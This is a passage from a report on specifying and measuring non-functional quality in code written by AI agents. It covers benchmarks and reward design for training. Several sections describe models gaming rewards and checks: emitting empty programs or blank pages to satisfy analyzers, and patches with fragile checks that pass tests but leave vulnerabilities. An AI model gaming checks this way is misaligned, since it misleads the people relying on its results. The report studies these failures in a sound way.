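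Misuse cases are a more specialized method for security, developed by Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl. An ordinary use case describes how someone achieves a goal with the system, such as downloading an invoice. A misuse case describes how someone could use the system to cause harm. The method has five steps, shown here for the invoice download:

1. Identify what is worth protecting: the invoices and the server's settings.
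2. Set a security goal for each: only the customer concerned can read an invoice, and no customer can read the settings.
3. Work out who might threaten these goals, and how: a customer who is signed in requests a file name that begins with `../`.
4. Estimate the risk: the attack takes no special skill and could expose every customer's invoices.
5. Write a requirement that is proportionate to the risk: the application refuses any name that leads outside the customer's folder.

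Misuse cases turn a vague wish for security into a functional requirement that a test can check and a test-based reward could include, at least for attacks that someone on the team can imagine. They don't help with the pasted layout code, which can cause trouble without anyone attacking the system.

Few ordinary projects seem to use such methods. None of the 13 architects in the Spanish study used a dedicated tool for non-functional requirements. One used a published requirements template and another grouped requirements under the headings of an older ISO quality standard. When the interviewers suggested a tool to support design decisions, five architects strongly rejected the idea of automating such decisions. One of the five also said that entering the necessary information would not be worth the time.

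### What developers tell their agents

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that coding agents make written requirements more important. An experienced developer may question an incomplete request, whereas a model may produce a plausible program with the same gaps. The article is an opinion piece with no new data. It also understates what models can fill in for themselves, since agents sometimes write secure code without a reminder, although most of their working solutions on the SusVibes benchmark were insecure.

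Many projects now have a file of standing instructions, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that a coding tool loads at the start of each session. This file would be a natural place for quality requirements. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 open-source repositories and classified the contents of a random sample of 332 by hand.

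| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing procedures | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Maintenance, including readability | 44.6% |
| Debugging and error handling | 25.3% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers rarely specify non-functional requirements, which is true of security and performance but not of maintainability. Almost half of the agent instruction files they studied include guidance on maintenance, and the rules on code style and architecture often serve the same purpose. One file, for example, requires agents to preserve the names and argument order of public functions so that other people's code keeps working.

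The NaPiRE respondents had the opposite emphasis. About 46% documented security requirements and 33% documented maintainability. The two studies cover different kinds of project and define their categories differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. One possible reason for the reversal is that developers write the instruction files and have to deal with badly organized code every day.

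The workshops in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) had similar findings. Fifteen people from seven organizations, including three of the study's authors, discussed their experience with generated code. Security came up repeatedly at one company, especially for programs in C and C++. But maintainability was the main concern, particularly in large code bases with parts 10 to 15 years old. Participants at another company found short pieces of generated code generally acceptable but larger systems hard to read and maintain.

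Sun and colleagues contrast this with 109 research papers on the quality of generated code. Security made up 33.6% of the attributes studied in those papers, performance 23.3%, maintainability 17.2% and readability 12.9%. They see a mismatch between research and practice, but most of it disappears if readability counts as part of maintainability, because the two together make up 30.1%, almost as much as security. The clearer difference is in performance, which researchers often study but the workshop participants did not stress.

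Their explanation for what researchers study is more convincing. Existing tools can measure security, performance and some aspects of maintainability directly from code, whereas reliability and usability depend on the whole system and the people who use it. Reliability made up only 5.2% of the attributes. Designers of training rewards are under the same pressure to choose what they can easily measure.

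### Do instruction files change the result?

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether instruction files help Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. The agents worked with no instruction file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Hidden tests graded 288 attempts.

The instruction file made almost no difference to correctness. Claude Code passed 53.3% of the time without it and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% of the time without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri examined the attempts that nearly passed and found mostly design or coding mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. But the experiment was small, and by Khatri's estimate it would have detected a true effect of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

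One result suggests that agents act on specific instructions. The file for one repository contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, compared with 3.67 without it, and finished about 24% sooner. The result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

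Khatri also cites a study in which instruction files reduced agents' running time and output, and another that found no significant effect on whether agents completed their tasks. None of these results shows whether a line about security makes an agent's code more secure. The closest evidence comes from the prompting experiments described earlier, in which naming the qualities to aim for improved the code but reduced the number of tests passed.

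### Agents that elicit requirements

If agents build what people ask for, another option is to have an agent ask better questions first. *iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of six agents that turns a rough idea into a full requirements document. An interviewer agent questions two others, which play an end user and a deployer, someone who has to install and run the software. An analyst then models the requirements, an archivist writes them up and a reviewer checks them. People can correct the drafts.

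Including a deployer is a good idea because the people who run a system care about things its customers never see. Interviewing a deployer about the invoice download might bring up the failing disk. But a simulated deployer can only raise concerns typical of such systems. The human corrections matter because they can add facts specific to this company, such as its plan to redesign its invoices next spring.

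*QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on conflicts between requirements. Five agents each represent one concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness (security and privacy) or responsibility. They all write requirements from the same project description. A coordinator looks for pairs of requirements with very similar wording and has a model decide whether they are duplicates, compete for the same resource or contradict each other. The agents then negotiate in up to three rounds of proposal, criticism and revision.

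In an example about a self-driving car, the safety agent allows up to 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data, so that the system has time to detect faults. The efficiency agent requires it within 30 milliseconds, so that the car can plan its route in real time. The agents settle on a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, and a thorough check of up to 500 milliseconds that runs when something looks abnormal. An engineer with a softgoal graph might have reached the same solution.

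QUARE produced 25–43% more requirements than comparable earlier systems and covered 98.2% of the relevant clauses in industry standards, though more requirements are not necessarily better ones. Its design also has two weaknesses for coding agents. It has no separate agent for maintainability, which it groups with legal and ethical compliance under responsibility. It may also miss conflicts between requirements that look unrelated, such as "operators can diagnose every failure" and "attackers learn nothing about the server", because its coordinator starts by looking for similar wording.

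Both studies judged the documents their systems produced, and neither had a coding agent build the software afterwards. Researchers could easily test whether the elicited requirements improve the code by giving an agent the same request with and without them, then comparing the security and maintainability of the patches. Eliciting requirements might also improve training tasks. Nobody could interview the stakeholders behind 800,000 pull requests, but a model could go through a quality checklist for each one and propose requirements that the issue left out.

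## How can a word like "maintainable" be turned into something checkable?

Two reviewers can disagree about whether a patch meets a requirement such as "the invoice layout must be easy to change". Requirements engineers have developed formats that replace such phrases with statements a person or a program can check. In 2026, several benchmarks began to judge agents' patches in a similar way.

### Scenarios, scales and fit criteria

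A *quality attribute scenario* describes one event and how the system should respond to it. Len Bass and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, coined the term, according to arc42's *specify quality requirements*, part of a project that publishes guidance for software architects. A scenario has six parts:

- *Source*: the person or thing that causes the event
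- *Stimulus*: the event itself
- *Environment*: the conditions at the time, such as normal operation or overload
- *Artifact*: the part of the system that the event affects
- *Response*: what should happen
- *Response measure*: how to decide whether the response was good enough

The response measure makes the requirement checkable. For example, "downloads are fast" might become "95% of downloads finish within two seconds". arc42 warns that the full template can be impractical. For a simple requirement, the stimulus, response and measure may be enough.

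The event can also be a change to the software. *Quality Scenarios*, a chapter of arc42's documentation template, separates usage scenarios, which concern the running system, from change scenarios, which concern modifying it. Maintainability requires change scenarios because it matters when a developer has a new task.

Planguage, a notation by the engineering consultant Tom Gilb, defines a quality as a position on a scale. An entry for the invoice layout could look like this:

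- *Scale*: working hours that a developer new to the code needs to change the design of every invoice
- *Meter*: two such developers each make three typical design changes, and the team averages their times
- *Past*: 3 hours, before the company added downloads
- *Fail*: more than 5 hours
- *Goal*: 3 hours

The scale defines what the company cares about, and the meter is one way to measure it. Separating the two would help in training, where nobody can pay developers to do timed work on every patch. A cheaper meter might time an agent making the design changes. If the scale is written down, it stays clear that the agent's time is a proxy for a developer's.

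A *fit criterion* is a measurable condition attached to a requirement written in ordinary language. The term comes from Suzanne and James Robertson's Volere requirements template, which also has a space for the reason behind the requirement. For the invoice layout, the criterion might be that at least nine of ten typical design changes require edits to only one file, and the reason might be that the company redesigns its invoices every year. The reason is worth recording because a developer could meet the criterion by putting the whole application in one file, which would defeat its purpose.

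### Three scenarios for the invoice download

The table contains one full scenario for each of the three faults in Patch A. The numbers are invented, and a real company would choose them according to the risk.

| Part | Security | Robustness | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A signed-in customer | A failing disk | A developer who did not write the download |
| Stimulus | Requests a file name that leads outside the customer's folder | Damages an invoice file | Has to add a tax number to every invoice |
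| Environment | Normal operation | Normal operation | Development, six months after release |
| Artifact | The download function | The download function and the log | The code that lays out invoices |
| Response | The application refuses the request | The customer learns that the download failed, and the log records why | Invoices on the site and in downloads show the number |
| Response measure | None of 50 attack names returns any content from outside the folder | All 20 damaged test files produce the right message and a log entry with the cause | The developer edits one program file, and all earlier tests still pass |

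The security scenario can be checked with an exploit test, which tries the attack from the misuse case under various disguised file names. Patch A fails and Patch B passes, but the test covers only the attacks on its list. For example, a patch that rejects names beginning with `../` would stop the most obvious attack but miss `./../`, which leads to the same directory.

For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a security team at the software company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious real-world vulnerabilities. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. They often closed only some of the routes to an attack, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

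To check robustness against malformed input, a test puts damaged invoice files in the customer's folder and requests them. Patch A fails because it reports that the files don't exist and logs nothing. The test doesn't need a broken disk, but damaged files can't reproduce some disk failures, such as extremely slow responses.

A follow-up change tests maintainability. The same agent receives the tax-number task twice, once starting from Patch A and once from Patch B, and hidden tests check both the site and the downloads. The agent edits the shared layout function in Patch B, but in Patch A it also has to find and edit the pasted copy, which breaks the one-file limit. If it misses the copy, the downloads fail the hidden tests.

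This check takes a lot of compute, since agents' results vary and each patch would need several follow-up attempts. Its result also depends on which change the company picks. If customers later want downloads to look different from the web pages, Patch A's separate copy would be easier to adapt. A fair check would need several plausible changes, chosen by someone who knows how the product is likely to change.

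### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. Its 150 tasks come from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers who maintain these repositories wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

An agent receives a short task description and the project's general guidelines on tests, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to infer more from the code.

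For each task, the maintainer writes a list of weighted criteria and decides which ones are *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be merged. Blockers include correct behavior but can also concern speed or design. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, so failing one of the others, such as readability or code style, only lowers the score.

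Ordinary tests check the behavior, and the project's own build and style commands check for mechanical problems. The less common checks work as follows:

- *Scope.* The maintainer lists the files that a patch may or may not touch and can limit the number of changed lines or files. A model can also check whether an edit stays within a particular function.
- *The agent's tests on the unfixed code.* The grading system runs the tests that the agent wrote against the original repository, where they must fail. A test that passes both before and after a bug fix would not have caught the bug.
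- *Model-graded criteria.* A model reads the patch alongside a written criterion about, for example, the project's conventions, and gives it a score. The patch meets the criterion if the score reaches a threshold.
- *Adapted tests.* A model adjusts the hidden tests, or the application code, to fit the names and wording that the agent chose. A valid solution then doesn't fail merely because it gave a function a different name, a fault that OpenAI found in many SWE-bench Verified tasks. But the adjusting model can make mistakes of its own.

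The maintainers also had to test their own criteria. Each tried to get a passing score with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether it would wrongly fail. They also wrote four solutions at different levels of quality to confirm that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

### Two patches that print the same warning

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to route them all through a new helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error.

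Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted each of these to go through the helper as a whole:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and then wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
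```

Both versions print the same text, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish them. They would behave differently if somebody later changed the helper to write warnings to a file. The maintainer's version would send the whole message to the file, while Opus 4.8's version would send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen. In a change scenario for this case, the stimulus would be "warnings must go to a file" and the response measure would be that a developer edits only the helper.

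The maintainer made consistent use of the helper a blocker. Suppose this criterion has a weight of 20, correct behavior 50, useful tests 20 and readability 10. Opus 4.8's patch meets every criterion except consistent use, so it would score 80 if that criterion were an ordinary one. Because it is a blocker, the patch scores zero.

Maintainers could disagree about whether a blocker is fair here. The task description asked for all warning logs to go through the helper, so the agent arguably failed to follow an instruction. But another maintainer might have merged the patch after a one-line comment, or fixed the logging while merging.

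### FrontierCode scores and Cognition's interest in them

FrontierCode's three versions have different rules, so scores from different columns of this table are not directly comparable. "Main" refers to the 100 hardest tasks in versions 1.0 and 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.0, Main | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 16% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | | |
| Kimi K3 | | 44.2% | 17.7% |
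| SWE-2 (Cognition) | | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 54.6% | 45.5% |

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best scores on version 1.0, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to attempts in which the agent looked up a solution online. That rule can only lower scores, so the rise from 34.3% to 54.6% on the Main tasks probably includes real progress, but scores from two different versions can't show how much.

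Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more repositories, including security patches and performance improvements, with 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request did not mention. These are functional requirements that nobody wrote down. A low score may therefore come from incomplete fixes, poor design or both, and the single published number doesn't separate them.

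In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged. During one audit, an agent found a security hole in a merged patch. A merge is therefore good evidence that the maintainer found the code acceptable at the time, but weaker evidence that the code was secure.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with a score of 50.0% for its new model on version 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, the same model scored 23.9% on version 2.0, while the leading models fell by only about 10 points.

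Despite this drop, Cognition is unlikely to have fitted its model to the older benchmark. It built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0, so the benefit of that training carried over to the new tasks. Cognition also published a result that makes its own product look weak.

Outsiders can't inspect the criteria, which is a harder problem. Cognition has a good reason for keeping the tasks private, which is to stop models from learning the answers. Epoch AI takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard.

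### Fixed rules: SWE-NFI

FrontierCode's criteria took a maintainer a week of work per task. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead applies one set of 92 rules to every task. The benchmark has 188 tasks from Python projects, and in each one an agent must improve existing code without changing what it does.

The rules cover documentation, error handling, use of outdated libraries, coding style and control flow. Of the 92, 71 are yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on silently discarding errors, which would catch one of Patch A's faults. The other 21 have a numerical threshold, such as a cyclomatic complexity of at most 10. Programs check all of the rules, so the same code always gets the same score. An agent's patch must first pass checks that it preserved the code's function. Its improvement is then:

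improvement = (rules met after − rules met before) / number of rules for that quality × 100

For example, one task asked for documentation and type annotations in a small file. There are 19 documentation rules. Claude Code's version met four more of them than the original file did, an improvement of 21.05 percentage points, and Codex's met two more, an improvement of 10.53 percentage points.

The best agent overall, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, preserved the required functions in 70.0% of its valid attempts. Among the patches that preserved them, several agents improved error handling and library use more than the human developers had. Xue and colleagues stress that every agent fell short of the humans on control flow, where humans gained 1.5 points on average and Codex, the best agent in that category, gained 1.3. But control flow has only 14 rules, so meeting one more adds 7.1 points.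 The gap between Codex and the humans is therefore equivalent to one extra rule in about every 36 tasks.

The documentation results raise doubts about what the rules measure. GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, had the highest improvement, at 8.1 points. Claude Code and Codex, both running models from 2026, improved less. The rules can check whether a function has a description but not whether the description is useful, so a model that adds a routine comment to every function scores well. Each agent's average also covers a different set of tasks, because each agent failed the preservation checks on different ones.

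To build the benchmark, Xue and colleagues searched merged pull requests for signs of quality improvements and scored 226,955 changed files. The score rose in 6,775 files and fell in 7,566. Most scores did not change, which is unsurprising because many of the changes probably had nothing to do with quality. But accepted changes by experienced developers lowered the score more often than they raised it, so the score probably captures only a small part of what those developers value.

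The researchers then built their tasks only from changes that had raised the score. This favors the human reference, because it includes only cases where a person happened to do well on these rules.

### Checks built around one design decision

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach between FrontierCode's individual criteria and SWE-NFI's general rules. It introduces 21 small C++ projects, each built around a single design decision. Every project has an obvious shortcut and a more maintainable solution, and both can pass the functional tests. A hidden program, called a structural oracle, then checks the code for signs of the shortcut.

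In one project, a function called `add` must support whole numbers at first, then two kinds of decimal number, and finally very large whole numbers. Most agents wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The maintainable solution is a single generic definition, called a template in C++, that works for any type. The oracle checks that the code has a generic definition and at most one version written for a specific type.

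Across 23 combinations of model and tool, 36.2% of solutions passed both kinds of check. The two best agents, based on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved 12 of the 21 tasks. Models did worse on tasks with several successive changes (20.6%) than on tasks with one (53.5%).

In 64 of the 483 cases, the code passed every functional test but failed the oracle. That is about 27% of the 239 solutions that passed the functional tests, which is a better estimate of how much a test-based reward would miss on tasks like these than the share of all 483 cases. Zhu and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents into shortcuts, so the share is likely to be lower in ordinary work.

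Some of the design judgments are debatable. Four one-line versions of `add` are easy to read, and the generic version also accepts two pieces of text and joins them, which nobody asked for. Another oracle looks for particular function names and text in the code as signs that the agent wrote a second parser instead of using the existing one. An agent could avoid these signs by writing the second parser with different functions. Zhu and colleagues tested each oracle on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but they wrote those solutions themselves.

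Five of the tasks were not solved by any model. The models may be weak at design, or the oracles may reject some good solutions. The agents also had only one attempt per task and could not compile or run their code, so most current tools would give them a better chance.

### What each kind of check can get wrong

A check is valid to the extent that patches pass it because they have the quality it is meant to measure. One way to assess this is to look for a bad patch that would pass and a good one that would fail, as FrontierCode's maintainers did. The examples below are hypothetical.

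| Check | Bad patch that could pass | Good patch that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit attempts | Blocks only the attacks on the list | Refuses the request with a different message from the one the test expects |
| Damaged input | Logs "error" for everything, if the test looks only for a log entry | Records the cause in a different log |
| Follow-up change with a limit on files | Puts unrelated code in one huge file | Splits text and layout into two small files that both need a simple edit |
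| Limit on complexity | Cuts a long function into arbitrary pieces | Has one long function that handles many simple cases in a clear list |
| Limit on files changed now | Pastes a copy of the layout code into one file, as in Patch A | Moves the layout code into a shared function, which touches a second file |
| Agent's tests must fail on the old code | Adds a test that calls a new function but never checks its result | Refactors code and adds tests for behavior that already worked |
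| Model as judge | Includes a persuasive comment that defends a bad design | Uses a sound design that the written criterion did not foresee |

Failures are easiest to trust when the check is an exploit attempt or a damaged input, because they show the patch actually behaving harmfully. A pass is weaker evidence, especially for security, where a single attack missing from the tests is enough to compromise the code. Fixed rules reliably detect the pattern they describe, but that pattern is only a proxy for the effort a later developer will need. In Patel and colleagues' study, for instance, the complexity and size of code did not predict how hard agents would find it to build on.

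Readability is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Measuring it directly would mean timing developers while they answer questions about unfamiliar code, which is too slow and expensive for most benchmarks.

Some design faults are easy for an expert to recognize but hard to anticipate in a check. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes adding a feature to a Mac application with the coding tool Windsurf and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The application can contact a server with or without an access token, but the agent wrote functions that required one. When this caused an error, the agent passed an empty string wherever there was no token. The program then worked, but anyone using those functions would have to know that an empty string meant "no token". The correct repair was to make the token optional, which is done in Swift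 by adding a question mark to the function's declaration.

No one would have written a rule about empty tokens in advance, but a model reviewing the patch with a general instruction to look for misleading values might find the fault. This flexibility is the main argument for including model-graded criteria, even though they are less reliable.

### Do the scores agree with human judgment?

The most direct way to test a quality score is to compare it with reviews of the same patches by experienced developers who haven't seen the score. *Introducing FrontierCode*, *SWE-NFI* and *Needle in the Repo* don't report such a comparison.

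Lu and colleagues come closest, because maintainers wrote and calibrated the criteria. They also report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) and in another as fewer misclassifications, which would also include good patches that fail. Xue and colleagues report good agreement between two of the researchers on which rules and tasks to include. This agreement shows that the researchers applied their definitions consistently, but it doesn't show that other developers would prefer the higher-scoring code.

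A comparison would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose a benchmark and a maintainer each accept 10% of patches. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 1% of patches and both would reject 81%, so they would agree on 82% of them. An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

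Maintainers also seem to disagree with one another, since those in METR's study rejected some human patches that had already been merged. A benchmark that uses one maintainer's criteria for each task may partly measure how well a model matches that person's taste. Having a second maintainer from the same project judge a sample of the patches would show how much of each score reflects a shared standard.

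## Can program analysis and tests supply the missing reward?

Follow-up changes and maintainers' criteria take too many resources to use on every attempt in training. Static analyzers, vulnerability detectors and timers take fewer, and several research teams have combined their scores with test results in the reward. The quality scores rose in most of these experiments, but correctness fell in some, depending partly on how the team combined the two scores. Some teams also graded the code with the same tool that had supplied the reward, which makes it harder to tell how much the code itself improved.

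### From warnings to a number

Yao and colleagues, who named their system REAL, use the simplest way to turn an analyzer's warnings into a reward: a program scores 1 if the detector finds no defect and 0 if it finds any. Robeyns and Aitchison give each warning a weight for its severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical problem. They add up the weights to get W, and the score is:

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

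A program without warnings scores 1. One low-severity warning (weight 1) cuts the score to 0.5, and one high-severity warning (weight 5) cuts it to 0.17. Unlike an all-or-nothing score, this formula gives a model some credit for fixing two problems out of three.

The formula suits short programs better than repositories. If a repository's existing code has a W of 300, every small patch scores about 0.003, no matter how clean it is. A reward for agents would have to count only the warnings that a patch adds or removes, much as SWE-NFI compares code before and after a change.

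Some analyzers search for fixed patterns, such as a call to a function known to be dangerous. REAL's security detector instead traces how data moves through a program. It marks where outside input enters ("sources") and where that input could do harm ("sinks"), and warns if data can get from a source to a sink without a safety check. In Patch A of the invoice example, the file name in the customer's request is a source and the command that opens the file is a sink. The detector covers 18 kinds of weakness, including path traversal, so it should flag the patch.

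Robeyns and Aitchison's analyzers would probably flag a different fault in Patch A, the discarded errors, because they warn about code that catches errors indiscriminately. The paper's list of example issues includes neither path traversal nor duplicated code.

### Sum, gate or constraint?

Let F be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be its score from an analyzer, between 0 and 1. A *weighted sum* rewards F and Q separately. A *gate* rewards Q only if the program passes its tests. A *constraint* sets a minimum standard that a program must meet before it gets any reward. The table applies one example of each to three programs.

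| Program | F | Q | Sum: 0.4F + 0.6Q | Gate: F × (0.4 + 0.6Q) | Constraint: 1 if F = 1 and Q ≥ 0.7, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, has no warnings | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Works, has many warnings | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Works, has few warnings | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |

With these weights, the program that does nothing scores higher under the sum than a working program with so many warnings that its Q is below one third.

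Giving tests more than half the weight would reverse this ranking, but it doesn't solve the problem when every attempt fails. Suppose a task is so hard that all eight attempts fail. Seven are serious, with a Q of 0.4, and the eighth is an empty file with a Q of 1. Even under 0.9F + 0.1Q, the empty file gets a reward of 0.10 and the others get 0.04. The original GRPO method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the empty file gets an advantage of +2.65 for any weight on Q above zero. Under the gate, all eight attempts get 0 and the group has no effect on the model.

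The gate's drawback is that a model learns nothing about quality from tasks it can't solve. The constraint is harsher, because a working but untidy program gets no more reward than a broken one. If the model seldom meets both conditions, most groups contain only zero rewards. The constraint also gives no reward for raising Q above 0.7.

A constraint can also apply to the average over many attempts. Training could maximize quality on the condition that at least 90% of attempts pass their tests. A penalty for failures would grow for as long as the pass rate stayed below 90%, so nobody would have to guess the right weight in advance. But this would still allow up to 10% of attempts to be empty programs.

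Masud and colleagues found in their survey that sums with fixed weights were common. They advise against any sum in which a proxy can make up for failed tests, and recommend treating correctness as a gate or a constraint. Constraints appeared only implicitly in the work they surveyed, for example when a team used test results to choose training examples. They also ask researchers to report how much their results depend on the weights.

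Another option is to introduce the rewards one at a time. Ouyang and colleagues started with output format, then added syntax, a static check and finally tests, moving to the next stage once the model did well enough. For DiffuCoder, a model that writes a program by refining all of it at once, training on the sum of the four rewards lowered the pass rate on a standard benchmark from 65.2% to 57.3%, while introducing them in stages lowered it only to 64.6%. The study did not measure code quality beyond correctness.

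### Trivial programs that satisfy an analyzer

Models trained only to avoid warnings can learn to write empty programs, as happened in an early run by Yao and colleagues. When they trained models this way again, the smallest one passed the type-annotation check 99.8% of the time, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The largest model's share fell much less, from 59.0% to 56.5%.

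*BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for web applications. With a reward based only on a compiler and a style checker, about 74% of the generated applications compiled, but they displayed a blank page. The code had a plausible outline followed by meaningless text. Adding a model as a judge removed the problem.

Rewards without tests don't always fail this badly. Ouyang and colleagues trained four models with only a static check as the reward, and three of them improved on most correctness benchmarks. Rewarding valid syntax alone was riskier, and made DiffuCoder worse on all five benchmarks. The runs lasted at most 719 steps, and longer training might have exposed more shortcuts. According to Kadam, gaming recurs wherever researchers optimize a single automatic signal of quality.

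The usual remedy is to include tests in the reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes a system called SecCoderX that has to manage without them, because its 24,000 training tasks have no test suites. It compares each new program with the one that the untrained model wrote for the same task. The reward is:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

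*Format* is 1 for a properly marked code block. *Security* is 2 if a detector model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. *Length* is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. *Similarity* measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 therefore gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An insecure program of normal length gets 2. An empty program counts as secure but gets 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3.

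This works like a gate that requires resemblance to earlier code instead of passing tests. It blocks empty programs but can't detect a program of the right length and shape that gives wrong answers. It would also reward maintainability poorly, since a much better design may look quite different from the original.

### Which form works best for speed?

The clearest comparison of these forms concerns speed, which is easier to measure than most qualities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming-contest problems for which they had many human solutions. They scored each program by ranking its running time against those of the human solutions.

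The table shows results on new problems for Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters. The last two columns count only correct programs that ranked in the fastest half and the fastest 30% of the human solutions, respectively. For the constraint row, programs had to pass their tests and rank in the fastest 30%.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
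| Tests only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Gate | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Constraint | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Gate with raw running time as the speed score | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |

Summing the rewards produced more fast, correct programs than tests alone, but lowered correctness by 11 points. The gate and the constraint produced even more fast, correct programs and left correctness almost unchanged. Chambon and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial reward that a sum gives to fast but wrong programs. They also cite Afterburner, an earlier system that summed the rewards. It made code faster overall, but the share of programs slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

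The last row shows that the formula alone is not enough. That method also rewarded speed only when a program was correct, yet it gained very little, probably because raw running times are noisy. When the researchers timed unchanged programs again on the machines used for training, the programs' rank against the human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average. The researchers then moved the timing to separate machines. They also wrote tests with larger inputs, because the original ones took only 0.088 seconds on average, too little to tell fast programs from slow ones.

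Noise may also explain why simple scores worked better than detailed ones. With the gate, giving a single bonus for reaching the fastest 30% put 29.8% of programs in the fastest half, compared with 24.3% for a bonus that rose continuously with the program's rank.

For larger models, choosing between the gate and the constraint can involve a tradeoff between speed and correctness. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the constraint raised the share of correct programs in the fastest half from 28.7% to 39.6% but lowered correctness from 60.0% to 55.7%. A gate with a few levels of bonus raised that share to 36.3% and left correctness almost unchanged at 59.6%. With Meta's CWM model, correctness fell by less than two points under either method.

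### Rewards for security and maintainability

REAL averages the detector's score with the fraction of tests passed, and gives −1 to a program that can't run. A program that passes every test but has a vulnerability therefore gets 0.5, as does a safe program that fails every test. Only a safe program that passes every test gets 1. REAL trains the model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO that uses a critic to estimate the baseline.

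Yao and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate correct, defect-free solutions. The table gives results for the largest model, which has seven billion parameters.

| Share of programs | Before training | Tests only | REAL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries: correct | 64.7% | 87.1% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Database queries: correct and secure | 58.8% | 3.5% | 85.9% | 72.9% |
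| Other security tasks: correct | 29.9% | 78.0% | 75.6% | 86.6% |
| Other security tasks: correct and secure | 11.0% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 46.3% |
| Algorithm puzzles: correct | 59.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 52.6% |
| Algorithm puzzles: correct and well annotated | 10.8% | 12.1% | 62.0% | 46.6% |

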